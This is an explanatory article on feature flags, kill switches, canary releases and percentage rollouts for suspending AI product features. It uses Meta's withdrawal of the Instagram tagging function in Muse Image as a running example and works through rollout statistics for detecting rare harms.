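# Feature flags, staged rollouts and server-side switches for suspending AI features

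## What it means to suspend part of an AI product

Feature flags, staged rollouts and server-side switches let a company control what people can do with software that is already running. Web companies use them to launch new functions gradually and to withdraw faulty ones without taking a whole site offline. Companies that run AI products use them too, and can often withdraw one function, one tool or one group's access while keeping the underlying model available to everyone else.

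### Meta and the Instagram function of Muse Image

On 7 July 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, launched Muse Image, a model that makes and edits pictures from written requests and is available mainly through the company's assistant, Meta AI. At launch, a user could type @ and the name of a public Instagram account, and Meta AI would use that account's photographs to make a new picture. This worked with any adult's public account, and the account's owner was not notified, as Axios reported in *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Owners who objected had to opt out. According to MacRumors' guide *Stop Others Using Your Instagram Photos in AI Prompts*, the setting was under "Sharing and Reuse", with separate toggles for posts and reels, and opting out would not delete pictures other people had already made.

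By 9 July SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, was urging all Instagram users to opt out, according to *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times. At 3:45 p.m. Pacific time on 10 July, a little over three days after publishing the launch post, Meta added a note to it. The function had "missed the mark", the company wrote, "so it's no longer available".

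The rest of the launch stayed available. The updated version of Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) still lists the model in Meta AI, more than 30 picture effects for Instagram Stories and image generation in WhatsApp chats. Users can still blend several photographs into one picture and sketch corrections onto the result. If the marketing-trade site PPC Land is right in *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool, preps Muse Image for advertisers* (2026), Meta removed only one use of the @-mention and kept a separate one for adding photographs that the user has uploaded.

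Three headlines appear to announce the end of the whole tool: *Meta pulls the plug on Muse Image following Instagram uproar* (Diaz, 2026), *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash* (Stan, 2026) and *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts* (Miller, 2026). The summary under Miller's headline, however, mentions only the function for @-mentioning accounts. The Associated Press was more exact in *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*, where Veiga (2026) wrote that Meta had shut down "a feature" of the tool.

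Later events show that Meta did not shut down the Muse Image model in July. On 1 September, fal (2026), a company that rents out access to AI models, began offering it to developers and businesses. Meta also sells it directly to developers for one cent per image through its Model API, which lets other companies' software send requests to Meta's models.

Meta probably spent most of the three days deciding what to do rather than switching the feature off. On 10 July Axios was still reporting that Meta had not changed its policy, and it quoted Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which built the model, on "being thoughtful about what the next steps for that product should be". Meta has not published how it carried out the technical step or how long that step took.

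### The path of one request

The following example shows where a provider can suspend part of an AI product. Suppose that on 8 July a user asked Meta AI for a birthday poster showing a friend on a bicycle in Paris, and named the friend's public Instagram account. Meta has not described how that function works internally, so the steps below are those of a typical AI product, with Meta's own details where the company has given them. The order varies by provider, and safety filters often run at more than one point.

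1. The app or website collects the user's words and any uploaded pictures and sends them to the provider's servers. It also determines what the user sees on the screen, such as a button, or a menu of account names that opens after the @ sign. The provider can hide either.

2. The servers check the account: who is asking, from which country, at what age, on which subscription. Muse Image launched with its Stories effects in the United States only and its WhatsApp function in a limited set of countries, so Meta needed some check of this kind from the first day. A provider can use the same check to refuse a function to one person or to a whole country.

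3. Software assembles the text that the model will read. Ahead of the user's words it places the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider adds to each conversation, and usually a list of the tools that the model may call. By editing this material the provider can tell the model to decline certain requests, or can drop a tool from the list. Dropping the tool is the firmer measure, because models sometimes fail to follow instructions.

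4. The servers pick a model. Providers commonly keep several in service; Meta lists versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 of Muse Spark, the model behind its assistant, side by side for developers. An operator can send requests to a different version, or stop sending them to one that misbehaves.

5. Safety filters examine the request. Many of these are classifiers, models trained to sort text or pictures into permitted and forbidden kinds. The provider can make them stricter, or block a subject outright.

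6. If the task needs a tool, the model writes a short structured message that names the tool and supplies its input. Ordinary software reads the message, runs the web search or the image generator, and hands back the result. That software can also refuse to run the tool.

7. The servers check the result and send it to the app for display. Here Meta's system also counts on a hidden watermark, Content Seal, which marks pictures from the Meta AI app as AI-generated. Even at this point the provider can withhold the reply.

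A request for an image can meet several of these barriers in a row. OpenAI (2025) described two in the system card (a public safety document) for the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025. The chat model could refuse to call the image generator. If the model did call it, classifiers could still flag the prompt and block the generator from producing anything. The first barrier depends on the chat model's training, while the second is separate software that an operator can adjust without changing the chat model.

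Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) describes Muse Image as a model that searches the web for facts and visual references, writes and runs code to draw accurate plots, and revises its own drafts. It can also plan a task with Muse Spark. Making one poster may therefore involve two models and several rounds of tool use, which gives the provider more places to intervene and more places to check afterwards.

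For the Instagram function, software had to confirm that the named account was public and that its owner had not opted out, then fetch the account's photographs. Most picture requests don't need this step. The model itself needed only the photographs. According to Meta, Muse Image can combine many reference pictures in a single request, including pictures of people, and the company's description does not limit where those pictures can come from. The simplest way to withdraw the function would be to stop fetching the photographs and leave the model unchanged. Meta has not confirmed that it did this, but the explanation is consistent with all the features that remained available.

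The feature more likely sat in the software around the model, so The Decoder's *Meta kills Muse Image feature that let anyone generate AI photos* is probably slightly off in writing that Meta pulled it "from its new Muse Image model". The difference matters to the people in the photographs because the model can still draw a person from a photograph. Meta removed a very convenient supply of strangers' photographs, but someone who saves a picture from a public profile and uploads it by hand still gives the model much the same material, subject to whatever Meta's content filters catch.

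### Deployment, release and the place of the switch

Engineers distinguish deployment, which puts code on machines, from release, which gives users access to what the code does, though users tend to experience the two as one event. Release can come weeks or months after deployment, and a company can undo a release without removing the code.

In June 2026, WIRED reported that the Meta AI app, which also serves the company's smart glasses, contained face-recognition software for a function called NameTag. Meta said the function did not yet exist. That was defensible in the sense that NameTag had not been released, since users had no such function to turn on. But much of it had been deployed, because the code was already on their phones. After the report, Meta issued a new version of the app with nearly all traces of the function removed. This goes further than switching a function off, because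 it removes the code as well as the access.

The case also shows why it matters where a decision runs. Server-side decisions run on the provider's machines, while client-side decisions run in the user's app or browser. If a provider only hides a button in the app, its servers may still answer the same request sent another way, such as from an old copy of the app. Refusing the request on the servers works regardless of what the app displays. For the poster in Paris, Meta could have removed the menu of account names on the client side, but only a server-side refusal would reliably have stopped the photographs from reaching the model.

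An on-device model is stored and run on the user's own phone or computer. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that anyone may download and run. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for private uses such as document analysis and personal assistants. A request to a downloaded copy doesn't have to pass through Meta's servers, so most of the seven steps above fall to whoever runs the copy, and Meta can't stop the request with an account check or server-side filter. Meta can stop requests to Muse Image on its servers as long as people reach the model through Meta's apps and API.

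Operators usually make these changes through the control plane, the systems used to change a service, and rarely by editing the software that answers users. An engineer might open an internal web page and set the Instagram function to "off", typically by changing a feature flag, a named value that the running software reads to decide whether to execute a piece of code. The control plane then passes the new value to the machines that handle users' requests. The control plane and the systems that answer requests can fail independently, so a service may keep answering normally while its operators are unable to change it.

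### Suspension, rollback, retraining and shutdown

News reports use "pulled", "killed" and "shut down" for quite different actions. This section distinguishes four of them, using July's launch as an example.

Suspending a function makes it unreachable while the rest of the product keeps running. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, stay the same, and the operator can reverse the suspension by turning the function back on. On the day it happens, outsiders can't tell a suspension from a permanent removal. Meta did not promise in its note that the function would return, and Reuters took the note to mean it had been discontinued, but only Meta knows whether the code for fetching Instagram photographs is still on its servers, switched off, or has been deleted.

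Rollback means returning to an earlier version of code, configuration, prompt or model. It is a natural remedy when a new version has broken something that worked in the old one. It can remove more than a suspension does, because it undoes everything that arrived with the new version. If Meta had rolled its assistant back to the version of 6 July, it would have removed the Stories effects and the editing tools as well as the Instagram function. Muse Image also had no earlier version to return to. Rolling back a model switches the product to an existing set of weights, so no training takes place.

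Retraining produces new weights. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026 and version 1.2 by 5 August. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage of Meta's announcement that describes much more training computation on coding tasks and a wider range of training environments. Meta was trying to add skill, but a company can also train a model to refuse a task or do it badly. The effect of training is harder to confine to one function than the effect of a switch, and the developer has to test the new model before relying on it. Retraining makes sense when the problem is the model's own behaviour. It would have been a roundabout remedy for the Instagram function, because people objected to where the photographs came from and to the lack of consent.

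A shutdown ends the whole service. Shutting down Muse Image would have meant no Stories effects, no pictures in WhatsApp and no sale to developers in September. A shutdown may be the right choice when a provider cannot tell which part is causing the problem, or cannot isolate it. But everyone loses the product, including people whose use of it had drawn no complaints.

Suspending a feature leaves the model's weights unchanged, so much of an AI product's safety depends on what surrounds the model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found that, before safeguards, the model's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached the company's "high risk" category. With layered safeguards in place, it judged the remaining risk of using the model within Meta AI acceptable. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, on a related model, likewise ties its rating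 to one setting, a chat interface within Meta AI. Some safeguards may be trained into the model, so a switch can't turn them off. Others are software outside the model, and an operator who turns one off by mistake makes the product riskier without changing the model.

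## How a feature flag turns code on and off at run time

A feature flag is a stored setting that lets a company keep two versions of a function on its servers and choose between them. When an operator changes the setting, the program switches to the other version, usually at the next request, without anyone installing new software.

### The parts of a flag

*Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) divides a flag into three parts. The toggle point is the place in the program where the two versions diverge. The toggle router is the code that determines which version a request gets. The toggle configuration is the stored setting that the router reads.

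Take a document editor with a button that summarises long documents using a language model. In simplified code, the flag might look like this:

```
# Toggle point
function summarise(document, user):
    if is_on("ai_summary", user, default = OFF):
        return ask_model("Summarise this document.", document)
    else:
        return headings_and_first_paragraph(document)

# Toggle router
function is_on(flag_name, user, default):
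    rules = local_configuration[flag_name]
    if there are no rules:
        return default
    for each rule, from top to bottom:
        if the rule matches the user:
            return the rule's answer
    return default

# Toggle configuration
ai_summary:
    1. everyone -> ON
```

While the flag is on, the editor sends the document to the model. If an operator changes the last line to OFF, the editor instead shows the document's headings and first paragraph, which ordinary code can extract. This summary is worse, but the page still loads and the button still works.

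The team has to write this fallback in advance, because a flag can only choose between code already on the servers. If the off branch is empty, switching the flag off may leave a blank panel or break another feature that depends on the summary, such as a weekly email digest. The team would then have to write, review and deploy a fallback during the emergency, causing the delay the flag was meant to avoid. At the file-storage company Dropbox, deploying new code to the web servers could take hours, and releasing a new mobile or desktop version took even longer (Mclaughlin, *Introducing Stormcrow*, 2017).

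The fallback also shouldn't depend on whatever operators may need to turn off. For example, sending the document to a smaller model is a reasonable fallback when the large one is overloaded, but it doesn't help if the complaint is that documents are going to a model at all.

Teams need to test the off state too. Ten on-off flags have 1,024 possible combinations, but Hodgson thinks teams don't need to test them all, since most flags don't affect one another. He recommends testing the combination the team expects to be live, then testing again with the newly released flags turned off.

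Where to put the toggle point depends on what the flag is for. Fowler (2010), in *Feature Flag*, advises developers to guard only the entry points of an unfinished feature, so if a single link on the home page leads to a new survey, hiding the link is enough. Hodgson points out that people may still reach a hidden feature if they find its web address, which matters little for a half-built survey. But an AI function that a company may have to withdraw needs a server-side check. For the summariser, the best place for that check is immediately before the call to the model.

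A flag can also control too many features at once. Hodgson gives the example of an online shop that puts a set of new features behind one flag, including a link for cancelling an order from the confirmation email. If the email code checks that flag directly, the team can't turn off the link without turning off everything else. His remedy is to have the email code call a small function that decides only whether to include the link. At first, this function returns the value of the broad flag. The team can later connect it to a separate flag by editing one place, however many parts of the program rely on the decision. A product with a single flag for all its AI features has the same problem. Splitting the flag takes a code change, so the developers need to do it before an incident.

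### Four kinds of flag, and the kill switch among them

Hodgson sorts flags by how long they should exist and how dynamic their decisions need to be.

| Kind | Purpose | Typical lifetime | How fast the setting must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release toggle | Hides unfinished or unreleased code | A week or two, sometimes longer for a planned launch | Can usually wait for the next software release |
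| Experiment toggle | Compares versions on different groups of users | Hours to weeks | Should stay fixed while the experiment runs |
| Ops toggle | Lets operators disable or reduce a function | Usually short, but a few stay indefinitely | Very fast, without a new release |
| Permissioning toggle | Gives some users, such as paying customers, different functions | Often years | Can be slow, although the answer differs from user to user |

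A flag can be called "dynamic" because its setting varies between users or because an operator can change it quickly. A flag for premium features is on for some users and off for others, under a rule that may stay the same for a year. A flag that protects against overload may have the same setting for everyone, but an operator has to be able to reverse it at once.

A kill switch is an ops toggle that a company keeps permanently. Hodgson describes kill switches mainly as protection against heavy traffic. An operator might turn off a recommendations panel that takes a lot of computing to generate, and one online retailer he advised kept toggles for turning off many non-critical functions just before a popular product went on sale. A switch for withdrawing a harmful AI function also has to work without a deployment and leave the product usable.

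Writers disagree about how long ops toggles normally last. In *Software Development with Feature Toggles*, Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams (2019) class them as long-lived, along with permissioning toggles and a fifth kind that developers use for testing and debugging. Hodgson expects teams to retire most ops toggles once they trust a new feature. Keeping them seems wiser for AI features, because a smooth launch is weaker evidence of safety when the provider may later replace the model or users may find a new way to misuse it.

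Teams get into trouble when they assume that a release flag will also serve as a kill switch. Fowler tells teams to remove a release flag's setting, and all the code that uses it, once the feature has settled in. Hodgson reports that some teams even add a "time bomb" that makes a test fail if a flag is still there after its expiry date. Removing the flag is sensible for a release, but for the summariser it would also remove the off branch, and probably the fallback, and the team may not notice until it needs them. Even if the team keeps the flag, its setting may be in the source code, where Hodgson prefers to keep settings that rarely change. Turning the summariser off would then require a deployment.

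A flag can change from one kind to another, and Hodgson argues that its management has to change too. In his example, a shop builds a recommendations section behind a release toggle, then uses an experiment toggle to test whether the section raises revenue, and finally keeps an ops toggle for extreme load. The toggle point can stay the same throughout. But the setting may move from a file that developers edit to an internal web page that product staff use, and a different group takes control of it when the flag becomes an ops toggle.

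He also recommends a plain description beside each setting. During an outage, an operator can learn very little from a name like "basic-rec-algo". For the summariser, a useful description might be "Shows headings instead of AI summaries; safe to turn off at any time."

### Rules for particular users

The summariser's one rule covers everyone, but most routers can give different users different answers. The program passes the router some facts about the request, which OpenFeature's *Glossary*, part of a vendor-neutral specification for feature flags, calls the evaluation context. Operators can then write targeting rules based on those facts:

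```
ai_summary:
    1. account is 48213          -> OFF
    2. country is Italy          -> OFF
    3. app version is below 4.2  -> OFF
    4. plan is paid              -> ON
    5. everyone else             -> OFF
```

The router uses the first matching rule, so their order matters. A paying customer in Italy matches rule 2 and gets the headings. If someone moved rule 4 to the top, that customer would get AI summaries again, and so would account 48213 if it had a paid plan. Rule 3 might be there because older versions of the app don't label the summaries as AI-generated.

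Dropbox's flag system, Stormcrow, checks each user against a list of groups from top to bottom. In Mclaughlin's example, Dropbox tests button colours on German-language users, gives English-language visitors a blue button, and leaves the feature off for everyone else. Rules can also turn a feature on for a set percentage of users, which makes gradual rollouts possible.

A rule can depend on out-of-date data. Stormcrow can target groups that Dropbox employees have selected from the company's historical records, but it updates those groups once a day, or later if the export goes wrong. A change to a Stormcrow rule reaches production within ten minutes, but if the rule refers to "accounts that have misused the summariser", an account that began misusing it this morning may keep its access until tomorrow. To block an account urgently, the operator would do better to name it directly in the rule.

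Keeping the rules outside the code also makes mistakes easier to undo. In *Flexible Feature Control at Instagram*, Instagram warns that a wrong condition in the code can leak a secret feature or make users' requests fail, and that engineers then have to wait for another rollout to reverse the mistake. Instagram outgrew its earlier flag tool, which held only a list of permitted users and a release percentage, partly because it wanted to target users by location.

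### Local copies, defaults, push and pull

In the summariser's code, the router reads a copy of the configuration on its own server. If it contacted a central flag server for every check instead, a change would take effect as soon as it reached that server, but each check would need a network call, and a busy page may check many flags. Dropbox decided against fetching its rules from a central database for this reason, and because a database failure could have disrupted every check at once. Dropbox instead sends a file of rules to all its production servers. A background process on each server watches the file and reloads it when it changes, without interrupting the server's work.

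Software on a phone or in a browser usually serves only one user. According to OpenFeature, it typically fetches that user's flag values in bulk and stores them, so the rules that determine those values can stay on the provider's servers.

A local copy can be out of date. Qiu, Teng and colleagues explain in *Safeguarding Dynamic Configuration Changes at Scale* that services at the travel company Airbnb keep running on the "last known good" settings if the central system fails. This is a good way to survive an outage. But suppose an operator switches off the summariser while one server has lost contact with the central system. That server goes on producing summaries, because the last settings it received still have the summariser on.

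The router uses the default written in the code only when it has no other value, so the default doesn't solve this problem. OpenFeature's *Flag Evaluation API* specifies that a program with no flag system connected gets the default its developer supplied. A new server that starts without configuration would therefore leave the summariser off, while an older server with a stale copy would leave it on.

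Developers need to choose each flag's default according to its effect. OFF is the cautious default for the summariser, but for a flag named "safety_filter" it is ON, because OFF would let every request through unfiltered.

OpenFeature's *Provider* specification recommends returning a reason with each flag value, such as TARGETING_MATCH, DEFAULT, CACHED, STALE or ERROR, so that operators can tell how the value was chosen. If some servers still report ON with the reason STALE after a feature is withdrawn, they would be a good place to start looking for a fault in delivering the flag change.

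Servers can keep their copies up to date in two main ways. With pull delivery, each server checks the central system for changes at regular intervals. If the interval is 60 seconds, a change reaches a server after 30 seconds on average and about 60 at worst, plus transfer time. A ten-second interval is quicker, but 100,000 servers would then send 10,000 requests per second, nearly all of which would return no changes. With push delivery, the central system tracks which servers need which settings and sends each change when it happens.

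Airbnb uses a pull system, in which a small program beside each service periodically fetches new settings. Facebook (now Meta) chose to push new settings to its servers instead. Tang, Kooburat and colleagues argued in *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015) that with pull, many polls would return nothing, and each would have to list every setting the server needed, which for many of Facebook's servers meant tens of thousands.

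A 2016 blog review of the paper found these arguments weak, since a pull system is simpler and the central machines don't have to store what each server needs. The reviewer is probably right for a smaller company, because 300 servers polling every ten seconds send only 30 requests per second. The case for push looks stronger at Facebook's size.

### Configerator and Gatekeeper at Facebook

Facebook's system, a well-documented example of flags at very large scale, has two main parts. Configerator stores settings of all kinds and delivers them to servers, while Gatekeeper uses some of those settings to determine which users get which features. In Hodgson's terms, Gatekeeper is the toggle router and Configerator manages the toggle configuration. A separate tool, MobileConfig, handles settings for phone apps.

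Gatekeeper builds each flag out of ready-made conditions, which Facebook calls restraints. A restraint might check a user's country, device or app, whether the user works for Facebook, or how many friends the user has. Gatekeeper then turns the feature on for a set percentage of the users who meet the conditions.

By 2015 Facebook's engineers had written hundreds of restraints and combined them into tens of thousands of flags. The front-end servers made billions of checks per second. Checking locally avoided network calls but still took up a significant share of the servers' processing power. Tang and colleagues considered this worthwhile because the flags let engineers try out new features quickly.

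Before a change to a setting goes live, Configerator runs automatic checks on the new value and another engineer reviews it. Changes that affect the website also go through tests in an isolated environment. Tang and colleagues gave approximate times for the steps that follow:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Automated canary test on some live servers | 10 minutes |
| Saving the change in the shared repository | 5 seconds |
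| Fetching the change from the repository | 5 seconds |
| Delivery to hundreds of thousands of servers | 4.5 seconds |

The canary test accounts for almost 98% of this time. The paper also describes engineers disabling faulty new code "instantaneously". By its own figures, this takes about 15 seconds if the change skips the canary test and more than ten minutes if it doesn't, excluding the time another engineer needs to review the change. Airbnb's system lets emergency changes bypass the normal pipeline and records them for later review.

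For the final step, Facebook used Zeus, its modified version of ZooKeeper, an open-source coordination service. A lead machine passed each change to hundreds of intermediate machines called observers, which notified a small program called a proxy on every server that used the setting. The proxy kept a copy on disk, so applications could still read their settings if every other part of Configerator failed, though the settings might be outdated.

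Servers received changes in the same order but not at the same moment. For a few seconds, some had the new setting and others the old one, so a user who reloaded a page could see a feature disappear and come back. Facebook left it to developers to make sure old and new settings could coexist.

As Facebook grew to millions of servers, ZooKeeper became a bottleneck. Some configuration files had reached 5 MB, and sending a file that large to 2,000 machines over a 10-gigabit connection takes at least eight seconds. The company found that frequent updates to such files could take tens of seconds to arrive. After a change, so many machines could also request the new version at once that they overwhelmed the service.

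Its replacement, Location-Aware Distribution, spreads the work among the receiving machines. A central distributor checks the data store for updates and arranges the machines that need them in a tree. The method combines push and pull. As changes occur, each machine gets a short notice from the machine above it, then requests the contents from that same machine.

With the new design, a distributor could support around 40,000 machines, up from 2,500, and files could be as large as 100 MB. Facebook required delivery within five seconds, but this was a design target, not a measured result. For a kill switch, the greater capacity matters more than the larger file size, because a typical flag is tiny and its new value shares the delivery system with everything else. Facebook also found the new design harder to debug, since it was unclear which machines a given update had passed through.

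In 2015, Facebook's engineers and automated tools changed settings thousands of times a day. A decade later, Meta was making more than 100,000 changes a day across roughly 10,000 services and millions of servers, according to Tang's *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure* (2025). Updates could still reach running programs within seconds, and the programs could apply them without restarting.

A bad setting spreads as quickly as a good one. In @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a Meta engineer reports that over 99% of the company's services use Configerator, and that automatic canary tests protect more than 80% of the services that could cause a large incident if they broke. The tests sometimes block a harmless change, which is annoying during a launch but could be serious when a feature must be withdrawn urgently. In *Trust But Canary*, a podcast announcement from April 2026, Meta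 said that safeguards become more necessary as AI speeds up developers' work.

### Prompts, thresholds and model names

Configerator carries many things besides feature flags, including alert rules, memory limits and machine-learning models of up to several gigabytes. A value that operators can change remotely is a feature flag only if the program uses it to choose which code to run.

OpenFeature similarly defines a flag as alternative paths through the code, with a set of rules for choosing between them. But its specification also allows a flag to hold text or structured data, and gives the order of items in a page header as one example. In a talk published by LaunchDarkly, a company that sells feature-flag software, a Facebook engineer described two separate tools that Facebook used. Gatekeeper returned yes or no, while Quick Experiment, which Facebook built on top of Gatekeeper, returned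 named values.

Some engineers distinguish flags from ordinary configuration options by who sets them and how long they last. According to interviews summarised by Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues, developers control flags and should eventually remove them, whereas end users control configuration options, which may be permanent. Who sets the value is the more useful test, because a test based on lifetime would exclude every kill switch. Instagram's opt-out setting for AI pictures was a configuration option because each account owner controlled it, while a setting that let Meta withdraw the function for everyone would be a flag.

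An edited system prompt is not a feature flag, because the program still runs the same code. If an operator adds "Do not summarise documents" to the summariser's stored prompt, the program still sends the document to the model, and the result depends on whether the model follows the instruction. But if the program chooses between two stored prompts, the value that controls the choice is a flag.

A filter threshold resembles a feature flag because the program uses it to choose between two paths. Suppose a classifier gives each document a risk score from 0 to 1, and the program blocks any document that scores at or above a stored number. Lowering the number from 0.8 to 0.6 makes the filter stricter. But the choice depends on the document as well as the setting, so the threshold is better described as an adjustable limit.

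A threshold of 0 blocks everything and one above 1 blocks nothing, so an operator could use the threshold as a switch in an emergency. It would be a clumsy substitute for a flag, because the classifier would still have to process every document and users would probably see a warning about unsafe content instead of the headings.

A model name held in configuration usually isn't a flag either. The program inserts the name into the same request each time, so changing it from version 2 to version 1 is a rollback. Deleting the name is an unreliable way to turn the summariser off, because the request may fail and show the user an error message. Developers can make the setting work as a flag by having the program recognise the value "none" and show the headings instead, but they have to add that code before anyone needs it.

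## Canary releases, percentage rollouts and dark launches

Most of Google's incidents begin when someone pushes new code or configuration, according to Google's chapter *Canarying Releases*. Companies therefore try changes on a limited scale first, and have three common ways of doing so.

In a canary release, operators give a change to a small group of users and compare that group's measurements with those of a control group still on the old version. If the canary group does worse, operators return it to the old version. The name comes from the caged birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas.

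In a percentage rollout, operators gradually raise the share of users who have the feature, and they can lower that share again. Cloudflare's *Percentage rollouts*, the documentation for a commercial flag service, suggests 5%, 25%, 50% and then 100%.

In a dark launch, the new code runs on real users' requests but the users never see the result.

| Method | Who is exposed | What the company learns |
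|---|---|---|
| Canary release | A small group, for a limited time | Whether the change does worse than the old version on chosen measurements |
| Percentage rollout | A growing share of users, eventually everyone | Whether problems appear as more people use the feature |
| Dark launch | Nobody sees the result, though the new code processes real requests | Whether the new code copes with real traffic, and how its output differs from the old |

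A canary is often the first stage of a percentage rollout. In Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, it is the stage where a few hours on a small group can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes, while subtler comparisons have to wait for larger stages. *Dark Launching* (2020) notes that some people say "dark launch" when they mean a canary release.

Operators can pick the canary group at random, by region, or from the company's own staff. *Canary Release* (2014) describes how Facebook gave employees the new version first, with every feature flag turned on. This finds broken features early, but hardly anyone outside the company would have had that combination of flags.

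### How a percentage rollout chooses its users

A company could store a list of everyone who has a feature, but it's simpler to calculate the answer each time. In simplified code:

```
function in_rollout(flag_name, user_id, threshold):
    number = hash(flag_name + ":" + user_id) mod 100
    return number < threshold
```

For user 48213 and the document summariser, the calculation goes as follows:

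1. The router joins the flag's name to the user's identifier, which gives "ai_summary:48213".
2. A hash function turns this text into a large number. The number looks random, but the same text always produces the same one.
3. The router divides the number by 100 and keeps the remainder, which is between 0 and 99.
4. If the remainder is below the threshold, the user gets the feature.

Suppose three users have the numbers 0, 7 and 64:

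| Threshold | User with 0 | User with 7 | User with 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | off | off |
| 1 | on | off | off |
| 10 | on | on | off |
| 100 | on | on | on |

At 1%, only users with the number 0 get the summariser. At 10%, users with the numbers 0 to 9 get it, so everyone in the 1% keeps it. A hundred numbers are too few for a 0.5% rollout, but the router can use 0 to 999 and set the threshold to 5.

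A threshold of zero turns the feature off for everyone the rule covers, because no number is below zero, but other rules may still turn it on. In one of Cloudflare's examples, one rule gives a new checkout page to all enterprise customers and another gives it to 25% of everyone else. Setting the 25% to zero in an emergency would leave the new page on for every enterprise customer.

If the operator later restores the old percentage, the same people get the feature back, according to *Stickiness*, part of the documentation for Unleash, another flag system. This is convenient after a short pause, but it also means that anyone the feature harmed will be exposed to it again.

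Operators can choose a new group of users by changing the text that the router joins to the identifier. Doing this during a 10% rollout would take the feature away from about nine in ten of its current users and give it to a similar number of new ones, so about 19% of all users would have had it at some point.

The calculation includes the flag's name so that each user gets a separate number for each flag. Without it, a user with the number 0 would be among the first to get every new feature. If three features launched in the same week, it would be hard to tell which had caused a complaint.

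The identifier can also belong to an organisation, which Cloudflare suggests when colleagues should all see the same thing. This would suit a summariser in a shared workspace. Cloudflare also allows a separate draw for each request, but only where users can tolerate inconsistent results. A 1% rollout by request reaches far more than 1% of people, because someone who makes 100 requests has about a 63% chance of getting the new version at least once. A team can roll out by request accidentally, because Unleash by default draws a random number when the program supplies neither a user nor a session identifier.

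### What a small canary can detect

A fault that affects many requests is easy to detect if the company measures errors separately for the canary and control groups. In Google's example, a new version receives 5% of traffic and fails on 20% of those requests. This raises the error rate across the whole service by only one percentage point, which operators might mistake for ordinary variation.

Rare harms are much harder to find. Suppose an AI product has 100 million daily users, and a new version harms one user in a million per day. At full release, this would be about 100 people a day. A 0.5% canary covers 500,000 people, so the expected number of cases in a day is 0.5. The chance of at least one case is:

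1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^500,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%

The canary would therefore probably run for a full day without a case. A 50% canary covers 50 million people and would produce 50 cases on average.

Medical researchers have a shortcut for judging how much reassurance they can take from seeing no cases. If none of n people has a particular side effect, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30. It follows from asking which risk, p, would leave only a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

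(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Suppose a company with 100 million daily users runs a 0.5% canary for a day and sees no cases of a particular harm among those 500,000 users. The 95% upper bound on the harm's daily rate is then about six in a million, which could still mean 600 people a day at full release. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a one-in-a-million harm, the company would need about three million users for a day, or a 3% canary. It could also run the 0.5% canary for six days, if the risk is independent and equal each day.

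The drug safety paper *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If 1% of the product's users are under 18, the 0.5% canary includes only about 5,000 of them. The bound for that group is six in 10,000, a hundred times weaker than the bound for all users.

All of this assumes that someone notices every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm as well as how many people it followed. If a company notices only one case in ten, its chance of noticing at least one in the 0.5% canary falls from 39% to about 5%.

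Ordinary failures can also hide a rare harm. Suppose the harm shows up as a crash, and one user in 1,000 has a crash on a normal day. In a 50% canary, each half would have about 50,000 crashes, and the two totals would typically differ by around 300 by chance. Fifty extra crashes would be too few to notice unless they had something recognisable in common, such as an unusual error message.

A larger canary also harms more people while it runs, about 50 a day in this example. Google advises starting with a small group and watching for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, before enlarging the group. This is sensible for most faults, but if even one case would be unacceptable, the company has to find the problem before any real user gets the new version.

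### Meta's canaries for phone apps

*MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) gives figures comparing the small and large canary releases that Meta uses to test changes to its phone apps' settings. After another engineer approves a change, Meta's system gives it to a random 0.5% of users for 30 minutes and uses another 0.5% as the control group. If key measurements get worse, the system reverses the change. Otherwise, it gives the change to 50% of users for four hours, with the other half as the control group, and watches mainly for crashes.

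In one month, Meta ran 81,014 canaries, which caught 15 bugs. All 15 went undetected in the 0.5% stage and were found in the 50% stage.

One of the bugs was in an experiment on a very small group of Android users. The 0.5% stage included only 0.5% of that group, and no problem showed up. The 50% stage, with 100 times as many users, recorded about 3,000 crashes, which engineers traced to a bad value in one version of the experiment. If the crashes came at a steady rate, the 0.5% stage, which was also shorter, would have had only about four.

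Another experiment moderately increased an app's memory use. Most phones had enough memory, but a small fraction of very cheap ones ran out and the app crashed.

These results fit the earlier calculation. If the one-in-a-million harm were spread evenly through the day, a 0.5% canary lasting 30 minutes would have about a 1% chance of including a case, while a 50% canary lasting four hours would include about eight on average.

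Guo and colleagues call small canaries "ineffective" for mobile apps, which seems a little strong. The 0.5% stage is meant to stop an obvious disaster before it reaches half of all users, and a month without one doesn't make the stage useless. It adds 30 minutes to each change, and if a setting crashed the app for everyone who received it, the crash would affect 0.5% of users instead of 50%.

Small canaries work well for the software in Meta's data centres, so Meta doesn't use 50% canaries there. Phones are different because Meta's apps run on thousands of Android models, with operating systems released over more than a decade. AI products have a similar problem even on uniform servers, because users' requests vary so much. A small canary of the summariser might include thousands of business reports but no Welsh tenancy agreements.

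### Why crash and error counts miss bad answers

Google advises teams to use at most about a dozen measurements for a canary, and to favour those that reflect problems users would notice. For an ordinary web service, it picks response codes, which show whether a request succeeded, and response times.

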